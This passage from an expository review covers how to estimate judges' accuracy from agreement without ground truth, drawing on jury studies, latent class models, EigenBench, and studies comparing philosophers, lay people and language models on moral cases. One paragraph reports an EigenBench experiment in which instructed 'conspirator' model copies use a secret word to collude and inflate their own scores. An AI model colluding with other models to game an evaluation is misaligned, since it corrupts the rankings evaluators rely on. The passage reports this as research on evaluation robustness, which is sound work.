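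Some of that gap comes from the votes, which are noisy and cover five broad dimensions of personality, so two of the six traits had to share one score. The rest may come from the shared model, but Zhang and colleagues say they cannot separate the two effects. They read the agreement among the three methods as a sign that a persona is consistent and do not claim that it resembles the person. The test was still useful for comparing ways of building a persona, since the self-reports and the votes ranked the five ways tested in the same order.

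## What agreement shows about accuracy when no one has the right answer

Researchers who use a stand-in for ground truth usually want to know how often the judges are right, but like Zhang and colleagues, they often have data only on agreement. The simplest case is two judges who answer yes or no to questions that each have one right answer, which nobody knows. Some value questions may have no single right answer, and accuracy in this sense does not apply to them.

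### The range that agreement allows

Suppose a geriatrician and an ethicist each mark 100 chatbot replies as acceptable or unacceptable, and agree on 80. On each of the 20 replies where they differ, exactly one of them is right. On each of the other 80, they are either both right or both wrong. Their average accuracy could therefore be as high as 90% (180 correct verdicts out of 200) if they are right on all 80, or as low as 10% (20 out of 200) if they are wrong on all 80.

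In general, let *p* be the share of cases on which the judges agree and *c* the share on which both are right. Then

average accuracy = *c* + (1 − *p*) / 2

Since *c* can lie anywhere between 0 and *p*, the average lies between (1 − *p*)/2 and (1 + *p*)/2. This range has width *p*, so it widens as agreement rises. Two judges who agree on half of the cases have an average accuracy between 25% and 75%, and two who always agree could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) starts from the observation that disagreement proves at least one judge is wrong, while complete agreement doesn't rule out any level of accuracy.

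He shows that we can learn a little more by counting how often each judge gives each verdict. Suppose a judge answers ten questions with "a" or "b". We don't know three numbers: how many answers in the key are "a", how many of the "a" questions the judge got right, and how many of the "b" questions. These numbers can combine in 286 ways, but only 35 remain possible once we know that the judge answered "a" four times and "b" six times. For example, if the key has seven "a"s and only one of the judge's "b" answers is correct, the other five "b" answers were to questions whose answer was "a", so the judge got two of those seven right.

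With several judges, the counts of accepted and rejected replies can show that the judges can't all meet a given standard, whatever the right answers are. Suppose that, of ten replies, an ethicist accepts nine and a user accepts three, and that we want each to be right on more than half of the acceptable replies and more than half of the unacceptable ones. The user can meet this standard only if at most five replies are acceptable, and the ethicist, who rejected one reply, only if at most one is unacceptable. Both can't be true of ten replies, so at least one judge falls short, though we can't tell from the counts which one. Corrada-Emmanuel likens such a check to a smoke alarm, which detects a problem without identifying its cause.

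He would like researchers who build an answer key from the verdicts of disagreeing experts to report the highest accuracy those experts could have had. His example is MT-Bench, a benchmark in which people compare pairs of chatbot replies. The human experts agreed about 80% of the time, which is hard to interpret by itself, though it sounds good. He also stresses that logic cannot show whether a correct key exists.

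### Independent errors and better-than-chance judges

To get from 80% agreement to a useful estimate, we need assumptions. Suppose both judges are right with the same probability *a* on every case, and their errors are independent, so that knowing one judge has erred on a reply tells us nothing about whether the other has. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

*p* = *a*² + (1 − *a*)²

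Solving for *a* gives

*a* = ½ (1 ± √(2*p* − 1))

For *p* = 0.8, the two solutions for accuracy are about 0.89 and 0.11. The second describes judges who are wrong about 89% of the time, and we can discard it only by assuming that the judges do better than chance. If the judges differ in accuracy, their average stays close to the first solution. For example, if one is always right and the other is right 80% of the time, their average accuracy is 90%.

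So the estimate has narrowed from anywhere between 10% and 90% to about 89%, but none of that narrowing came from the data. We can reasonably assume that experts do better than chance on practical matters, such as whether a reply gives the right dose of a drug. But on a moral question where a whole society shares a prejudice, its members may do worse than chance while agreeing with one another.

Independence can fail even if the judges never meet. Suppose both judges are always right on the easy half of the replies, while on the hard half each is right 55% of the time, independently of the other. Their true accuracy is 77.5%. They agree on about 75% of the replies, which the formula converts into an accuracy of about 86%. This estimate is too high only because the same replies are hard for both judges.

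### Judges and juries

Courts have the same difficulty as evaluators of chatbots, because nobody can look up whether a jury reached the right verdict. *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts* (Spencer, 2006) used two studies that had asked presiding judges how they would have decided the case. Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel covered more than 3,500 American criminal trials in the 1950s. The National Center for State Courts covered 290 trials that ended in a jury verdict in 2000 and 2001, in Los Angeles, Washington, the Bronx and Maricopa County, Arizona.

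Judge and jury agreed in 80% of the older cases and 77% of the newer ones. Chance alone would have produced 62% agreement in each study, because both judges and juries convict most defendants. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.47 for the older cases and 0.38 for the newer. Putting the agreement rates into the formula gives a jury accuracy of 89% for the older cases and 87% for the newer.

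Spencer argues that these figures are probably too high. Judge and jury see the same evidence and face the same community pressures, so they are likely to err together, and cases that are difficult for one are usually difficult for the other. The formula also assumes they are equally accurate, while judges are probably a little better on average. For the newer cases, he calculated that the estimate for juries would fall from 87% to 82% if judges were 10 percentage points more accurate than juries, and to 78% if shared difficulty and shared errors accounted for 11.5 points of the agreement.

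He therefore offers 87% as a ceiling, which is a sensible use of the formula. But the ceiling assumes that juries are right more than half the time, which the agreement rate cannot establish. It also applies only to these 290 trials, which were not a random sample.

Spencer also distinguishes two meanings of a correct verdict. In the procedural sense, a jury is right to acquit a guilty defendant if the prosecution has not proved its case. In what he calls the omniscient sense, a verdict is right if it matches what an impartial observer with perfect information would decide. The formula works for both, but the likely dependence between the judge's and jury's errors differs. A witness who lies convincingly may mislead both judge and jury, making both wrong in the omniscient sense even if they applied the law properly to the evidence. The daughter's question is similarly ambiguous, since the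 best advice could mean the best given what she knows about her father or the best given how he would actually fare.

### Estimating error rates with latent classes

With more judges, researchers can estimate each judge's error rates instead of only a single average. A *latent class model* assumes that every case belongs to one of a few unobserved classes, such as acceptable and unacceptable replies, and researchers look for the error rates that best reproduce the pattern of verdicts. Each judge has a false-positive rate, the share of unacceptable replies that the judge accepts, and a false-negative rate, the share of acceptable replies that the judge rejects. Researchers must also estimate the *prevalence*, which is the share of replies that are acceptable.

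Whether the data can determine these unknowns depends on how many judges there are. Two judges produce four patterns of verdicts, and because the shares of the four patterns must add up to 1, they supply three independent numbers. Three judges produce eight patterns and seven independent numbers. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, a review of these methods in medicine, compare the two counts for one population:

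| Judges | Unknowns | Independent numbers in the data |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |
| 5 | 11 | 31 |

Three judges are thus the minimum without further assumptions. The link between the unknowns and the data comes from independence within each class. If θ is the prevalence, α a judge's false-positive rate and β the false-negative rate, the share of replies that all three judges accept should be

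θ(1 − β₁)(1 − β₂)(1 − β₃) + (1 − θ)α₁α₂α₃

The first term covers acceptable replies that nobody rejected by mistake, and the second covers unacceptable replies that everybody accepted by mistake. The other seven patterns have similar formulas.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate judges' error rates by repeated approximation without knowing the right answers. A researcher can begin by treating the majority verdict on each case as true and calculating each judge's error rates from that. The next step is to use those rates to calculate the probability that each case belongs to one class or the other, giving more weight to judges with lower error rates. The researcher then recalculates the error rates from these probabilities and repeats the two steps until the estimates settle. Dawid and Skene's data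 included five anaesthetists' ratings of the same patients' fitness for surgery.

Walter and Irwig illustrate the result with three radiologists who read the chest X-rays of 1,692 men from asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the membrane around the lungs. All three found thickening in 34 men and none found it in 1,513, so they disagreed on 145. Under the model, an estimated 5.4% of the men had thickening. The first and third radiologists wrongly reported it in an estimated 1% or so of the men without it, and the second in 3.5%. The three missed an estimated 24%, 36% and 25% of real cases, respectively. The standard errors of these last estimates are between 11 and 17 percentage points because, by the model's estimate, only about 90 men had thickening.

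These rates imply that a man had about a 27% chance of having thickening if only the first radiologist marked him as positive, and about a 6% chance if only the second did. A simple majority vote would have classified both men as healthy. Treating the majority as the truth also makes the radiologists look more accurate than they were, because a man with thickening counts as healthy if two of them miss it. Measured against the majority, the first radiologist appeared to miss only 14.5% of cases.

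Two judges can be enough to estimate error rates without knowing the right answers, if both judge two different populations. *Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) shows that giving two tests to two groups with different prevalences makes it possible to estimate both prevalences and two error rates for each test. Each group supplies three independent numbers, so there are six numbers for six unknowns. This works only if each test has the same error rates in both groups. For chatbots, an ethicist and a user could judge replies from a strong language model and a weak one. The estimates would be wrong if unacceptable replies from the strong model were harder to spot, as they may well be.

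### What correlated error does to the estimate

Walter and Irwig warn that clinicians with similar training tend to misclassify the same patients. They then agree more often than they would if their errors were independent, and because the model treats the excess agreement as skill, its estimates of everyone's error rates are too low. A judge who does not share the common errors can also look worse than the rest. The second radiologist may have been less accurate than the other two, but Walter and Irwig note that he may have used different criteria, or that the other two may have made the same mistakes. Similarly, when raters stand in for ground truth, a user who notices something that two ethicists were trained to overlook would look less accurate than the ethicists.

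With three judges, a latent class model has no spare data to test its assumption that their errors are independent. Four judges leave six degrees of freedom, enough to test the model's fit, but the test may have little power, and a poor fit can have other causes. Some violations would not affect the fit at all. Suppose that on 20% of replies a confident tone draws every judge towards the wrong verdict, and each judge independently follows the tone 90% of the time. On the other 80% of replies, each judge is independently right 90% of the time. Their real accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%. The model would fit their verdicts perfectly and estimate their accuracy at 90%, however many such judges took part, because the classes it recovers are "seems acceptable to judges like these" and "seems unacceptable to judges like these". To detect the error, a researcher needs at least some cases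 with an answer key, to count how often judges, whether people or language models, make the same mistakes.

Spencer used a latent class model to go beyond his simple formula. Since he had only two verdicts per trial, he added the judge's and the jurors' ratings of how strongly the evidence favoured conviction. In his two preferred versions, the juries' estimated accuracy was 83% to 85% and the judges' was 87% to 88%. In one of them, juries convicted 25% of the defendants who were truly not guilty and acquitted 14% of those who were guilty, while the judges would have convicted 37% and acquitted 2%. About 10% of the people juries convicted were not guilty.

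These figures depend considerably on the choice of model. Spencer's preferred models imply that about 28% of the defendants were not guilty. The share is 15% in a model with no direct link between the true state and the strength-of-evidence ratings, and 94% in one with no direct link between the true state and the verdicts. He could reject both because they fitted the data worse. But all the models he fitted assume that judge and jury err independently, given the true state and the evidence ratings, and he writes that testing the models directly would require trials whose true outcome is known with some certainty.

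### Three judges who share a prejudice

Scores can mislead in the same way as verdicts. Suppose an ethicist, a panel member and a user score the same replies, and the scores of any two of them correlate at 0.49. A model with one common factor fits these correlations exactly if each judge has a *loading* of 0.7, meaning that the judge's scores correlate with the factor at 0.7. In this model, the correlation between two judges is the product of their loadings, and 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

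The three correlations would be the same whether the common factor was the quality of the advice or a shared liking for fluent prose. The general factor in a multitrait-multimethod matrix is ambiguous in the same way. A mixture of quality and fluency would also fit. For example, if the two are unrelated, loadings of 0.5 on quality and 0.49 on fluency give a correlation of 0.49, because 0.5² + 0.49² ≈ 0.25 + 0.24.

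Averaging the judges' ratings does not help, because it cancels their individual quirks but keeps whatever they have in common. The average of the three judges correlates with the shared factor at 0.86, and the average of 20 such judges at 0.97. If that factor is fluency, a larger group only measures fluency more precisely.

A researcher who suspects fluency can measure it. If a separate fluency score correlates at 0.7 with each judge, the correlation that remains between two judges after removing its influence is

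(0.49 − 0.7 × 0.7) / (1 − 0.7²) = 0

In that case fluency accounts for all of their agreement, but the judges are not necessarily prejudiced, because people who think carefully about a problem may also write about it more clearly. Editing the replies to change the prose but keep the advice would be a better test. Both methods can detect only prejudices that somebody has thought of, and the researcher is least likely to think of the ones that everybody shares.

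### Triangulation

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they test whether an exposure causes a disease, since people who drink or smoke differ from others in many ways. *Triangulation in Aetiological Epidemiology* (Debbie Lawlor, Kate Tilling and George Davey Smith, 2016) sets out a method called *triangulation*, in which researchers combine results from several approaches that address the same causal question but have unrelated main sources of bias. Where possible, they also state in advance which way each bias would push the result. Agreement is most convincing when the biases would push in opposite directions, because the biases alone would then have produced disagreement.

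The condition is stricter than using several methods, and it helps in choosing judges for the two replies to the daughter. Reply B advises her to move her father soon. An exhausted carer has reason to favour it, and social workers who put safety first or a panel whose briefing opened with figures on falls would probably favour it too. If all three preferred Reply B, their biases could explain the agreement. If all three preferred Reply A, which accepts the father's refusal for now, their agreement would be much better evidence because it would go against their likely biases. An ethicist's support for Reply B would likewise be informative if the ethicist's training stresses respect for patients' refusals.

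Triangulation requires knowing the direction of each bias, which people will dispute on value questions. Someone who thinks that social workers weigh risk correctly will not call their leaning a bias. Triangulation also assumes that all the approaches address the same question, but the daughter may be judging what her family can bear while the geriatrician judges what is best for the father.

### Whether varied evidence always confirms more

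Triangulation relies on what philosophers of science call the *variety-of-evidence thesis*, the idea that, other things equal, evidence from varied sources confirms a hypothesis more than the same amount of evidence from one source. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann argued in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) that the thesis has exceptions. A simplified version of their model shows why. Each source is either reliable and gives the true answer, or unreliable and answers at random. Suppose a source has a 20% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one says yes 10% of the time.

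Now compare two yeses from one source with one yes from each of two independent sources:

- With one source, the chance of two yeses is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.208 if the hypothesis is true and 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.008 if it is false. The evidence favours the hypothesis by 26 to 1.
- With two sources, the chances are (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1)² = 0.0784 and (0.8 × 0.1)² = 0.0064, so the evidence favours the hypothesis by about 12 to 1.

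The single source gives stronger support because a source that answers at random would seldom say yes twice, so the second yes makes it much more likely that the source is reliable. In this version of the model, two yeses from one source count for more than one yes from each of two sources when the probability that a source is unreliable, multiplied by the probability that an unreliable source says no, exceeds one half. Here the product is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

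François Claveau replied in 2013 that unreliable sources are often systematically biased, not random. If an unreliable source always gives the same answer, its second yes adds nothing. With the same numbers, two yeses from one source then favour the hypothesis by only 3.5 to 1, while two from independent sources still favour it by about 12 to 1. Fully independent sources therefore again give stronger support than fully dependent ones. But Claveau also found exceptions when sources are partly independent. He and Grenier extended these in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (2019), showing that the thesis can fail however likely the sources are to be unreliable. They conclude that it is at best a rule of thumb.

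Systematic bias is a more realistic assumption than random error for all four groups, so extra judging time is usually better spent on a different kind of judge. But if a researcher doesn't yet know that a group's verdicts are stable, repeating them may be more useful than adding a new group. Having raters judge the same replies twice would expose anyone who clicks at random.

### EigenBench

Some researchers use agreement directly as a score. *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) ranks language models by how well they follow a set of values, using the models themselves as judges. Each set of values is a list of criteria called a constitution. The one for "universal kindness" has eight, such as preferring the response that shows real caring over one that performs it. Two models answer the same question, usually from an online forum, and a third decides which answer fits the criteria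 better, without knowing which models wrote them. A statistical model then uses tens of thousands of these comparisons to estimate what share of its trust each judge places in each model.

The final score of a model is a weighted average of the trust it receives, and the weight of each judge is that judge's own score:

*t*ⱼ = Σᵢ *t*ᵢ *T*ᵢⱼ

Here *T*ᵢⱼ is the share of judge *i*'s trust that goes to model *j*. Each score depends on the others, but only one set of scores satisfies the definition and adds up to 1. Suppose the first of two models gives 60% of its trust to itself and 40% to the second, while the second gives 30% to the first and 70% to itself. A simple average would score them 0.45 and 0.55. The weighted scores are about 0.43 and 0.57, because the second model's judgments count for more.

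The method therefore rests on the premise that models which behave more in line with the values are also better judges of them. Chang and colleagues doubt that this holds for every value. They think it probably holds for kindness, but see no reason why plain-spoken models should be better at recognising plain speech. If most of the models share a mistaken idea of kindness, relying on the premise makes the result worse, because the models that best fit that idea have the most influence.

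In one check, seven people, including some of the researchers, each compared the kindness of answers to about 50 questions. Chang and colleagues turned each person's choices into scores for eight models and measured the distance between two judges by adding up the differences in their scores. The average distance was 0.3133 between two people and 0.3130 between a person and a model, so they concluded that models approximate human judgments about as closely as people approximate each other. However, their formula for the first figure includes each person's zero distance from themselves. Without those zeros, it would be about 0.37, so the models were somewhat closer to people than people were to one another.

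Each person's scores came from only about 400 comparisons, which makes them noisy. Noise affects both sets of scores when two people are compared, but mainly one when a person is compared with a model, so it could explain some of the models' apparent advantage. The check also tested the verdicts of individual models, not the weighted consensus that the method reports. Seven people, some of whom designed the method, are a thin sample of human opinion about kindness. Their agreement with the models is a small piece of convergent evidence, and there is no independent way to tell whether both groups reward the same mannerisms.

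The other main check used questions with right answers. GPQA is a set of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. Fifteen models answered them and judged one another's answers without seeing the answer key, and the researchers compared the consensus ranking with the models' true scores. The consensus put 93 of the 105 pairs of models in the right order and ranked all nine of the better models above the six weaker ones. Among the top nine, it reversed 11 of 36 pairs and ranked the model with the third-highest true score eighth.

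The GPQA result is good evidence that models can identify stronger models without an answer key when the questions have factual answers. Each science question has one right option and three wrong ones, so models that know the answer converge on it, while those that don't may pick different options. This pattern isn't guaranteed for kindness, where a common style of training could lead many models to the same wrong view. The result also provides little evidence on whether better models are better judges, because the most trusted model had only about 1.6 times the weight of the least trusted, and a simple average would probably have given a similar ranking.

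In two further experiments, researchers deliberately changed the models and observed the scores. In the first, Chang and colleagues took Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that had scored lowest of six on a constitution about being loving. The original scored 1426 points, a copy that other researchers had trained on that constitution scored 1573, and a copy with the constitution in its instructions scored 1579. The scores therefore respond to something the training changed, whether that is a loving disposition or loving vocabulary.

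In the second experiment, the researchers told some copies of a model to include a secret word, "plebeian", in their answers and to prefer any answer that contained it. They added between one and five of these conspirators to three ordinary models, and the conspirators' scores rose rapidly with their number. The ordinary models kept roughly the same positions relative to one another, partly because the conspirators did not always follow their instructions. Chang and colleagues expect that a more forceful instruction would let the conspirators dominate the ranking once they were in the majority. A tendency that many models learn from similar training data could raise their scores in the same way, without anyone planning it.

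## Studies that compare experts, lay people and language models on the same cases

Researchers can test for some of a judge's weaknesses without knowing the right answer. They change something that should not matter, such as the order of two cases or the wording of a question, and see whether the verdict changes. If training in ethics makes people better judges of value questions, these changes should affect philosophers' verdicts less than other people's.

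### Order and wording effects on philosophers

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave hypothetical moral cases in different orders to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. The order affected all three groups' judgments by similar amounts.

Specialists in ethics, or philosophers who took more time, might still do better. Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested this in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all PhDs, and 921 academics with graduate degrees in other subjects. They asked half the participants to reflect on each case and on other ways of describing it, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. On the first case, these participants took about twice as long as the rest.

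Some of the cases were versions of the trolley problem. In one, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and someone can save them by flipping a switch that sends it down a side track, where it will kill one. In the others, the only way to save the five is to push a hiker into the boxcar's path or drop someone there through a trapdoor. Participants rated the act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), with 4 as neutral. Flipping the switch scored 3.2 on average when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, so order alone moved the average rating from slightly good to slightly bad.

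Philosophers were as susceptible to the order effect as other academics, and the instruction to reflect did not reduce it. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26% gave the two cases the same rating when the switch case came first, and 56% did when it came second. Among the other philosophers, the share rose from 42% to 52%. The analysis included only 99 specialists, so the difference between the two shifts could be due to chance, but it does not suggest that specialising helps.

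Wording had an even larger effect. In one case, a disease will probably kill 800 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain, and another has a one in four chance of saving everybody and a three in four chance of saving nobody. When the text counted the people each programme would save, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble. When it counted the people who would die, 79% did, although the programmes were the same. For the other academics, the figures were 43% and 83%. (All four include a matching case about a nuclear accident.)

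At these rates, a randomly chosen philosopher and a randomly chosen academic from another field would make the same choice about 69% of the time if both read the version about deaths. Two random philosophers would agree only about 40% of the time if one read about deaths and the other about lives saved. A researcher who gave every judge the same wording would therefore find that experts and outsiders confirm each other, but part of their agreement would come from the wording. Researchers can guard against this by randomizing the wording and order.

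David Mandel has suggested that the participants may be reasoning well. If "200 people will be saved" means at least 200, and "600 will die" means at least 600, then preferring the certain option in the first version and the gamble in the second is sensible. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the same wording should then have produced the same choices wherever it appeared, but participants' choices moved towards an even split when they had just seen a similar case with the opposite wording. They allow that some other reading could make the pattern rational.

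Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later tested five such effects on moral philosophers and lay people in a preregistered experiment. In one case, a man on a pier can make loud noises to draw a shark away from five swimmers, but the shark will then kill a fisherman. Some participants read that the noise would result in the five being saved, and others that it would result in the fisherman being killed. Across the five cases, the wording influenced both groups. The effect was smaller among philosophers, but the difference was not statistically significant.

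In the individual cases, philosophers were clearly susceptible only to whether a version of the disease problem described people as being saved or dying. Lay people were susceptible to that and to the wording of the shark case, although Horvath and Wiegmann acknowledged that the shark result would not survive a correction for testing several effects. They also found that people in both groups probably don't judge their own acts differently from someone else's, a bias others had reported in philosophers. They concluded that philosophers may do better on particular cases, but that nobody can predict which ones without testing.

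These experiments tested quick verdicts on short puzzles, some of which philosophers invented to set intuitions against each other. They are evidence against treating an ethicist's verdict as more stable than anyone else's. But an ethicist who writes to the daughter about her father can also point out a consideration she has overlooked. To test that, researchers have to compare people's reasoning.

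### Reasoning about prepared and unprepared cases

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, divided moral reasoning into five tasks: finding the morally relevant features of a situation, weighing them, explaining why they matter, reaching a conclusion, and noticing what further information would help. They took 12 short cases from earlier research and collected answers from 22 lay people and six language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For each case, they kept the best of the lay answers. They then recruited 590 people online to compare pairs of answers and choose the better one on each task.

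A statistical model turned the assessors' choices into a score for each language model, with the lay answers at zero. For example, GPT-4o scored 0.33 at finding the relevant features, which means assessors would prefer its answer to the lay one about 58% of the time. It did significantly better than the lay people on four of the five tasks, and none of the six language models did significantly worse on any.

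Kilov and colleagues doubted that this was a fair test. The published cases might have been in the models' training data. More importantly, whoever writes such a case has already made some of the moral judgments by leaving out irrelevant details and using words like "steal". A person in a real situation has to work out which details matter.

For a second experiment, they took everyday stories from an unpublished collection, removed the morally loaded language and surrounded the relevant features with irrelevant details. A moral philosopher chose the best 12 stories. They also collected answers from professional philosophers, used the answers of nine of them, and recruited 586 new assessors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet now scored −0.35 at finding the relevant features, so assessors would prefer its answer to a lay person's only about 41% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek's model were also significantly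 worse than the lay people at this. No model differed significantly from the lay people at explaining why features matter or at reaching a conclusion.

The second experiment used different lay answers as its zero point, so the models' scores could have fallen because those answers were better. But better answers would probably have lowered the scores on all the tasks, whereas several models fell mainly at finding and weighing features. This supports the researchers' view that the published cases had already set out which features mattered and how much. In a real message, the daughter might mention her father's garden, his neighbour and a broken boiler, and a good adviser must notice that the neighbour checks on him every evening.

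The philosophers did no better than the lay people on any of the five tasks, contrary to what the researchers expected. Because all the assessors were lay people, the experiment cannot show whether philosophers reason no better about everyday cases or whether the assessors failed to recognise better reasoning. The selection of answers may also have favoured the lay group, because the researchers chose the best of four to six lay answers per case but only the best of three from philosophers.

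The assessors also did not agree very strongly with one another. On average, 73% of those who saw a given pair of answers sided with the majority. The design called for eight assessors per pair, and if all eight had chosen at random, the average majority would have been about 64%. Random choices pull every score towards zero, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest advantage for philosophers.

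### Experts, crowdworkers and people who wanted support

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) used 200 text conversations in which one person describes a personal problem and another tries to help. The opinion of the person with the problem was sometimes on record. Three experts, three language models and a larger number of crowdworkers rated the helpers' replies on 21 questions from four frameworks for judging empathic communication, three from earlier research and one introduced in the paper. The experts as a group gave 3,150 ratings, as did the models, and the crowdworkers gave 2,844.

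The researchers measured agreement with a *weighted kappa*, which corrects for chance like the ordinary kappa but penalises a three-point difference on the scale much more than a one-point difference. The median across the 21 questions was 0.58 between experts and 0.60 between the experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model used for the main comparisons. The median between the experts and the crowdworkers is 0.20 in the paper's discussion but 0.33 in its detailed results.

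The first two figures do not show that the model was as good a judge as an expert, because Kumar and colleagues compared the model with the median of the three experts' ratings but compared the experts with one another individually. The median is steadier than a single expert's ratings, so a typical fourth expert would probably also have agreed with it more closely than the experts agreed with each other. The crowdworkers had the same advantage but still fell far behind.

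The crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. For example, when a person in distress got the reply "Anyone in your life you could reach out to?", the experts called it a weak attempt to explore the person's feelings, because it left the person to find support elsewhere, but the crowdworker gave it the highest mark. The crowdworkers for one framework had an hour of training and still did not match the experts, even on whether a reply tried to explore the person's feelings. Averaging several crowdworkers' ratings did not close the gap either.

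One of the four frameworks asks how far a reply would make the person who shared the problem feel understood, validated or cared for, and these people had given their own ratings. On six of its nine questions, the crowdworkers' ratings were closer than the experts' to those of the people seeking support. The median weighted kappa was 0.33 for the crowdworkers and 0.11 for the experts. So although the experts and the model look better in the comparisons above, the experts were poor judges of whether the person felt understood, and the model, which agreed with them, probably was too.

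Kumar and colleagues offer another explanation. People who have just received help may rate it generously out of politeness, and crowdworkers may rate generously too, so the two groups' ratings could agree without their having noticed the same things. Weighted kappa is sensitive to this shared tendency towards high marks. An ordinary correlation ignores the overall level of the scores, so comparing correlations would help show whether the crowdworkers also recognised which replies had helped more.

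The experts also seem to have had trouble keeping the questions apart. For eight of the nine questions in this framework, their ratings on the other questions predicted more than 90% of the variation in their rating (reported as a variance inflation factor above 10). In a matrix of traits and methods, this would be poor discriminant validity. The experts appear to have had a single general impression of each reply, as the users did in the invented matrix.

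The experts agreed with one another much more on some questions than on others. The median weighted kappa was 0.77 for whether a reply gave practical advice, which is visible in the text, but 0.29 for whether it communicated an understanding of the person's feelings, which requires interpretation. If experts rate the two replies to the daughter, they will therefore probably agree well on whether a reply mentions home nursing and much less on whether it takes her father's wishes seriously.

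### Whether models judge like lay people or like lawyers

On empathy, the models were closer to experts than to the crowd, but a study of legal judgments found the opposite. Courts often ask what a reasonable person would have thought or done, and judges tend to answer from their own intuition. In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) repeated three published experiments on how lay people make such judgments, using language models in place of the participants. Arbel ran each of about 10,000 simulated decisions in a separate session, so no answer could influence a later one.

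The models' judgments resembled those of lay people where lay people depart from legal textbooks:

- In judging carelessness, they gave more weight to what people usually do than to whether a precaution was worth its cost.
- They thought that a lie about the essential nature of a transaction undermines consent more than other lies, even lies that matter more to the person deceived.
- They considered hidden fees more enforceable than fair, and their judgments on contracts were closer to those of consumers than to those of legal professionals.

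The models were better at identifying which factors matter to people than at estimating how much each matters. They exaggerated some effects and understated others.

Arbel's result and the one on empathy are compatible because the tasks differ. Kumar and colleagues gave the model questions from their four frameworks with instructions for applying them, as one would with a trained annotator. Arbel wanted the models' untutored reactions and designed the experiments so that knowledge of legal doctrine would not help. A model may produce either kind of judgment, depending on what a researcher asks for. If so, researchers cannot assume that it represents the same group of people across tasks.

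Separate sessions stop a model from adjusting its answers for consistency, but the same model produces all the answers. A thousand sessions therefore show how reliable one judge is, and do not replace a thousand people, whose errors would differ from one another.

### The same verdicts for different reasons

Judges can also reach the same verdict for different reasons. In one example, a man at a toll booth is asked whether he should be paying, and he says no, because he stole the car. Three annotators rejected the excuse, and two of them marked it as irrelevant, since stealing a car has no bearing on whether he owes the toll. Seven language models also rejected it, but all marked it as morally wrong.

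*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) used 500 short items from an existing set of ethical questions, 100 in each of five areas. Five people with a broadly Central European background judged the items, with three people judging each one. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, which the study classed as *frontier models* (the most capable at the time), gave the same verdict as the human majority on 88.3% to 88.9% of items. Pairs of these human raters agreed on 88.1%.

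In three of the five areas, people and models also chose their reasons from a fixed list. For everyday wrongs, they could mark any of ten principles, such as avoiding harm, telling the truth and keeping promises. The researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of principles both judges marked by the number at least one of them marked. If one judge marks harm and dishonesty, and another marks dishonesty and disrespect, they share one of three principles, an overlap of 0.33. Where judges could choose only one reason, the researchers counted how often two judges chose the same one.

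| Reasons for a verdict | Two people | Two frontier models | A person and a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday wrongs: principles (overlap) | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Excuses: principles (overlap) | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Excuses: why the excuse fails or succeeds (same choice) | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Justice: why an expectation is fair or unfair (same choice) | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

A person and a model shared fewer reasons than two people did, but for everyday wrongs the gap was modest (0.35 versus 0.42). People often cite different principles for the same verdict, and a wrong act may violate several. The person-model figures also include four smaller open models, so they do not describe the frontier models alone. The frontier models resembled one another (0.69) far more than people did.

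This similarity weakens any vote among models, and the verdicts show this even without the reasons. Every item had two possible answers, so two models that depart from the human majority on the same item must agree. Each frontier model departed from the majority on about 11% of items. If they did so independently, two of them would depart together on about 1.3% of items and agree on about 80% overall. Pairs of frontier models agreed on 91.2% of items on average, which implies that they departed together on about 7%. So when one of these models disagreed with the human majority, a second one also did about six times in ten.

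A vote among three models cannot correct a mistake that two of them share. Disagreeing with the majority of three annotators is not always a mistake, since the models may have been right on some of these items and others were probably ambiguous. Either way, a vote adds little when the models mostly give the same answer.

The shared reasons suggest that the problem would persist on new cases. In judging excuses, people cited promise-keeping more often than any other principle, while the models cited it much less and put more weight on harm, respect and justice. Suppose the daughter once promised her father never to move him out of his house. Three models might all agree that she should arrange the move because all three give the promise too little weight. The second and third models' answers would then add almost no information, although the unanimity would look like strong support. On items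 where promises make no difference, the same models would match people's verdicts.

Models and people selected their reasons from a list, and Machidon and colleagues stress that these need not be what produced the verdict. Part of the difference may also come from how each group understood the categories. For instance, the difference in how often they chose "irrelevant" could reflect a looser reading of the instructions. Even so, two judges who give the same reasons are less likely to have reached their verdicts independently than two who give different ones, so it is worth collecting reasons as well as verdicts.

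### Rubrics written by philosophers and by models

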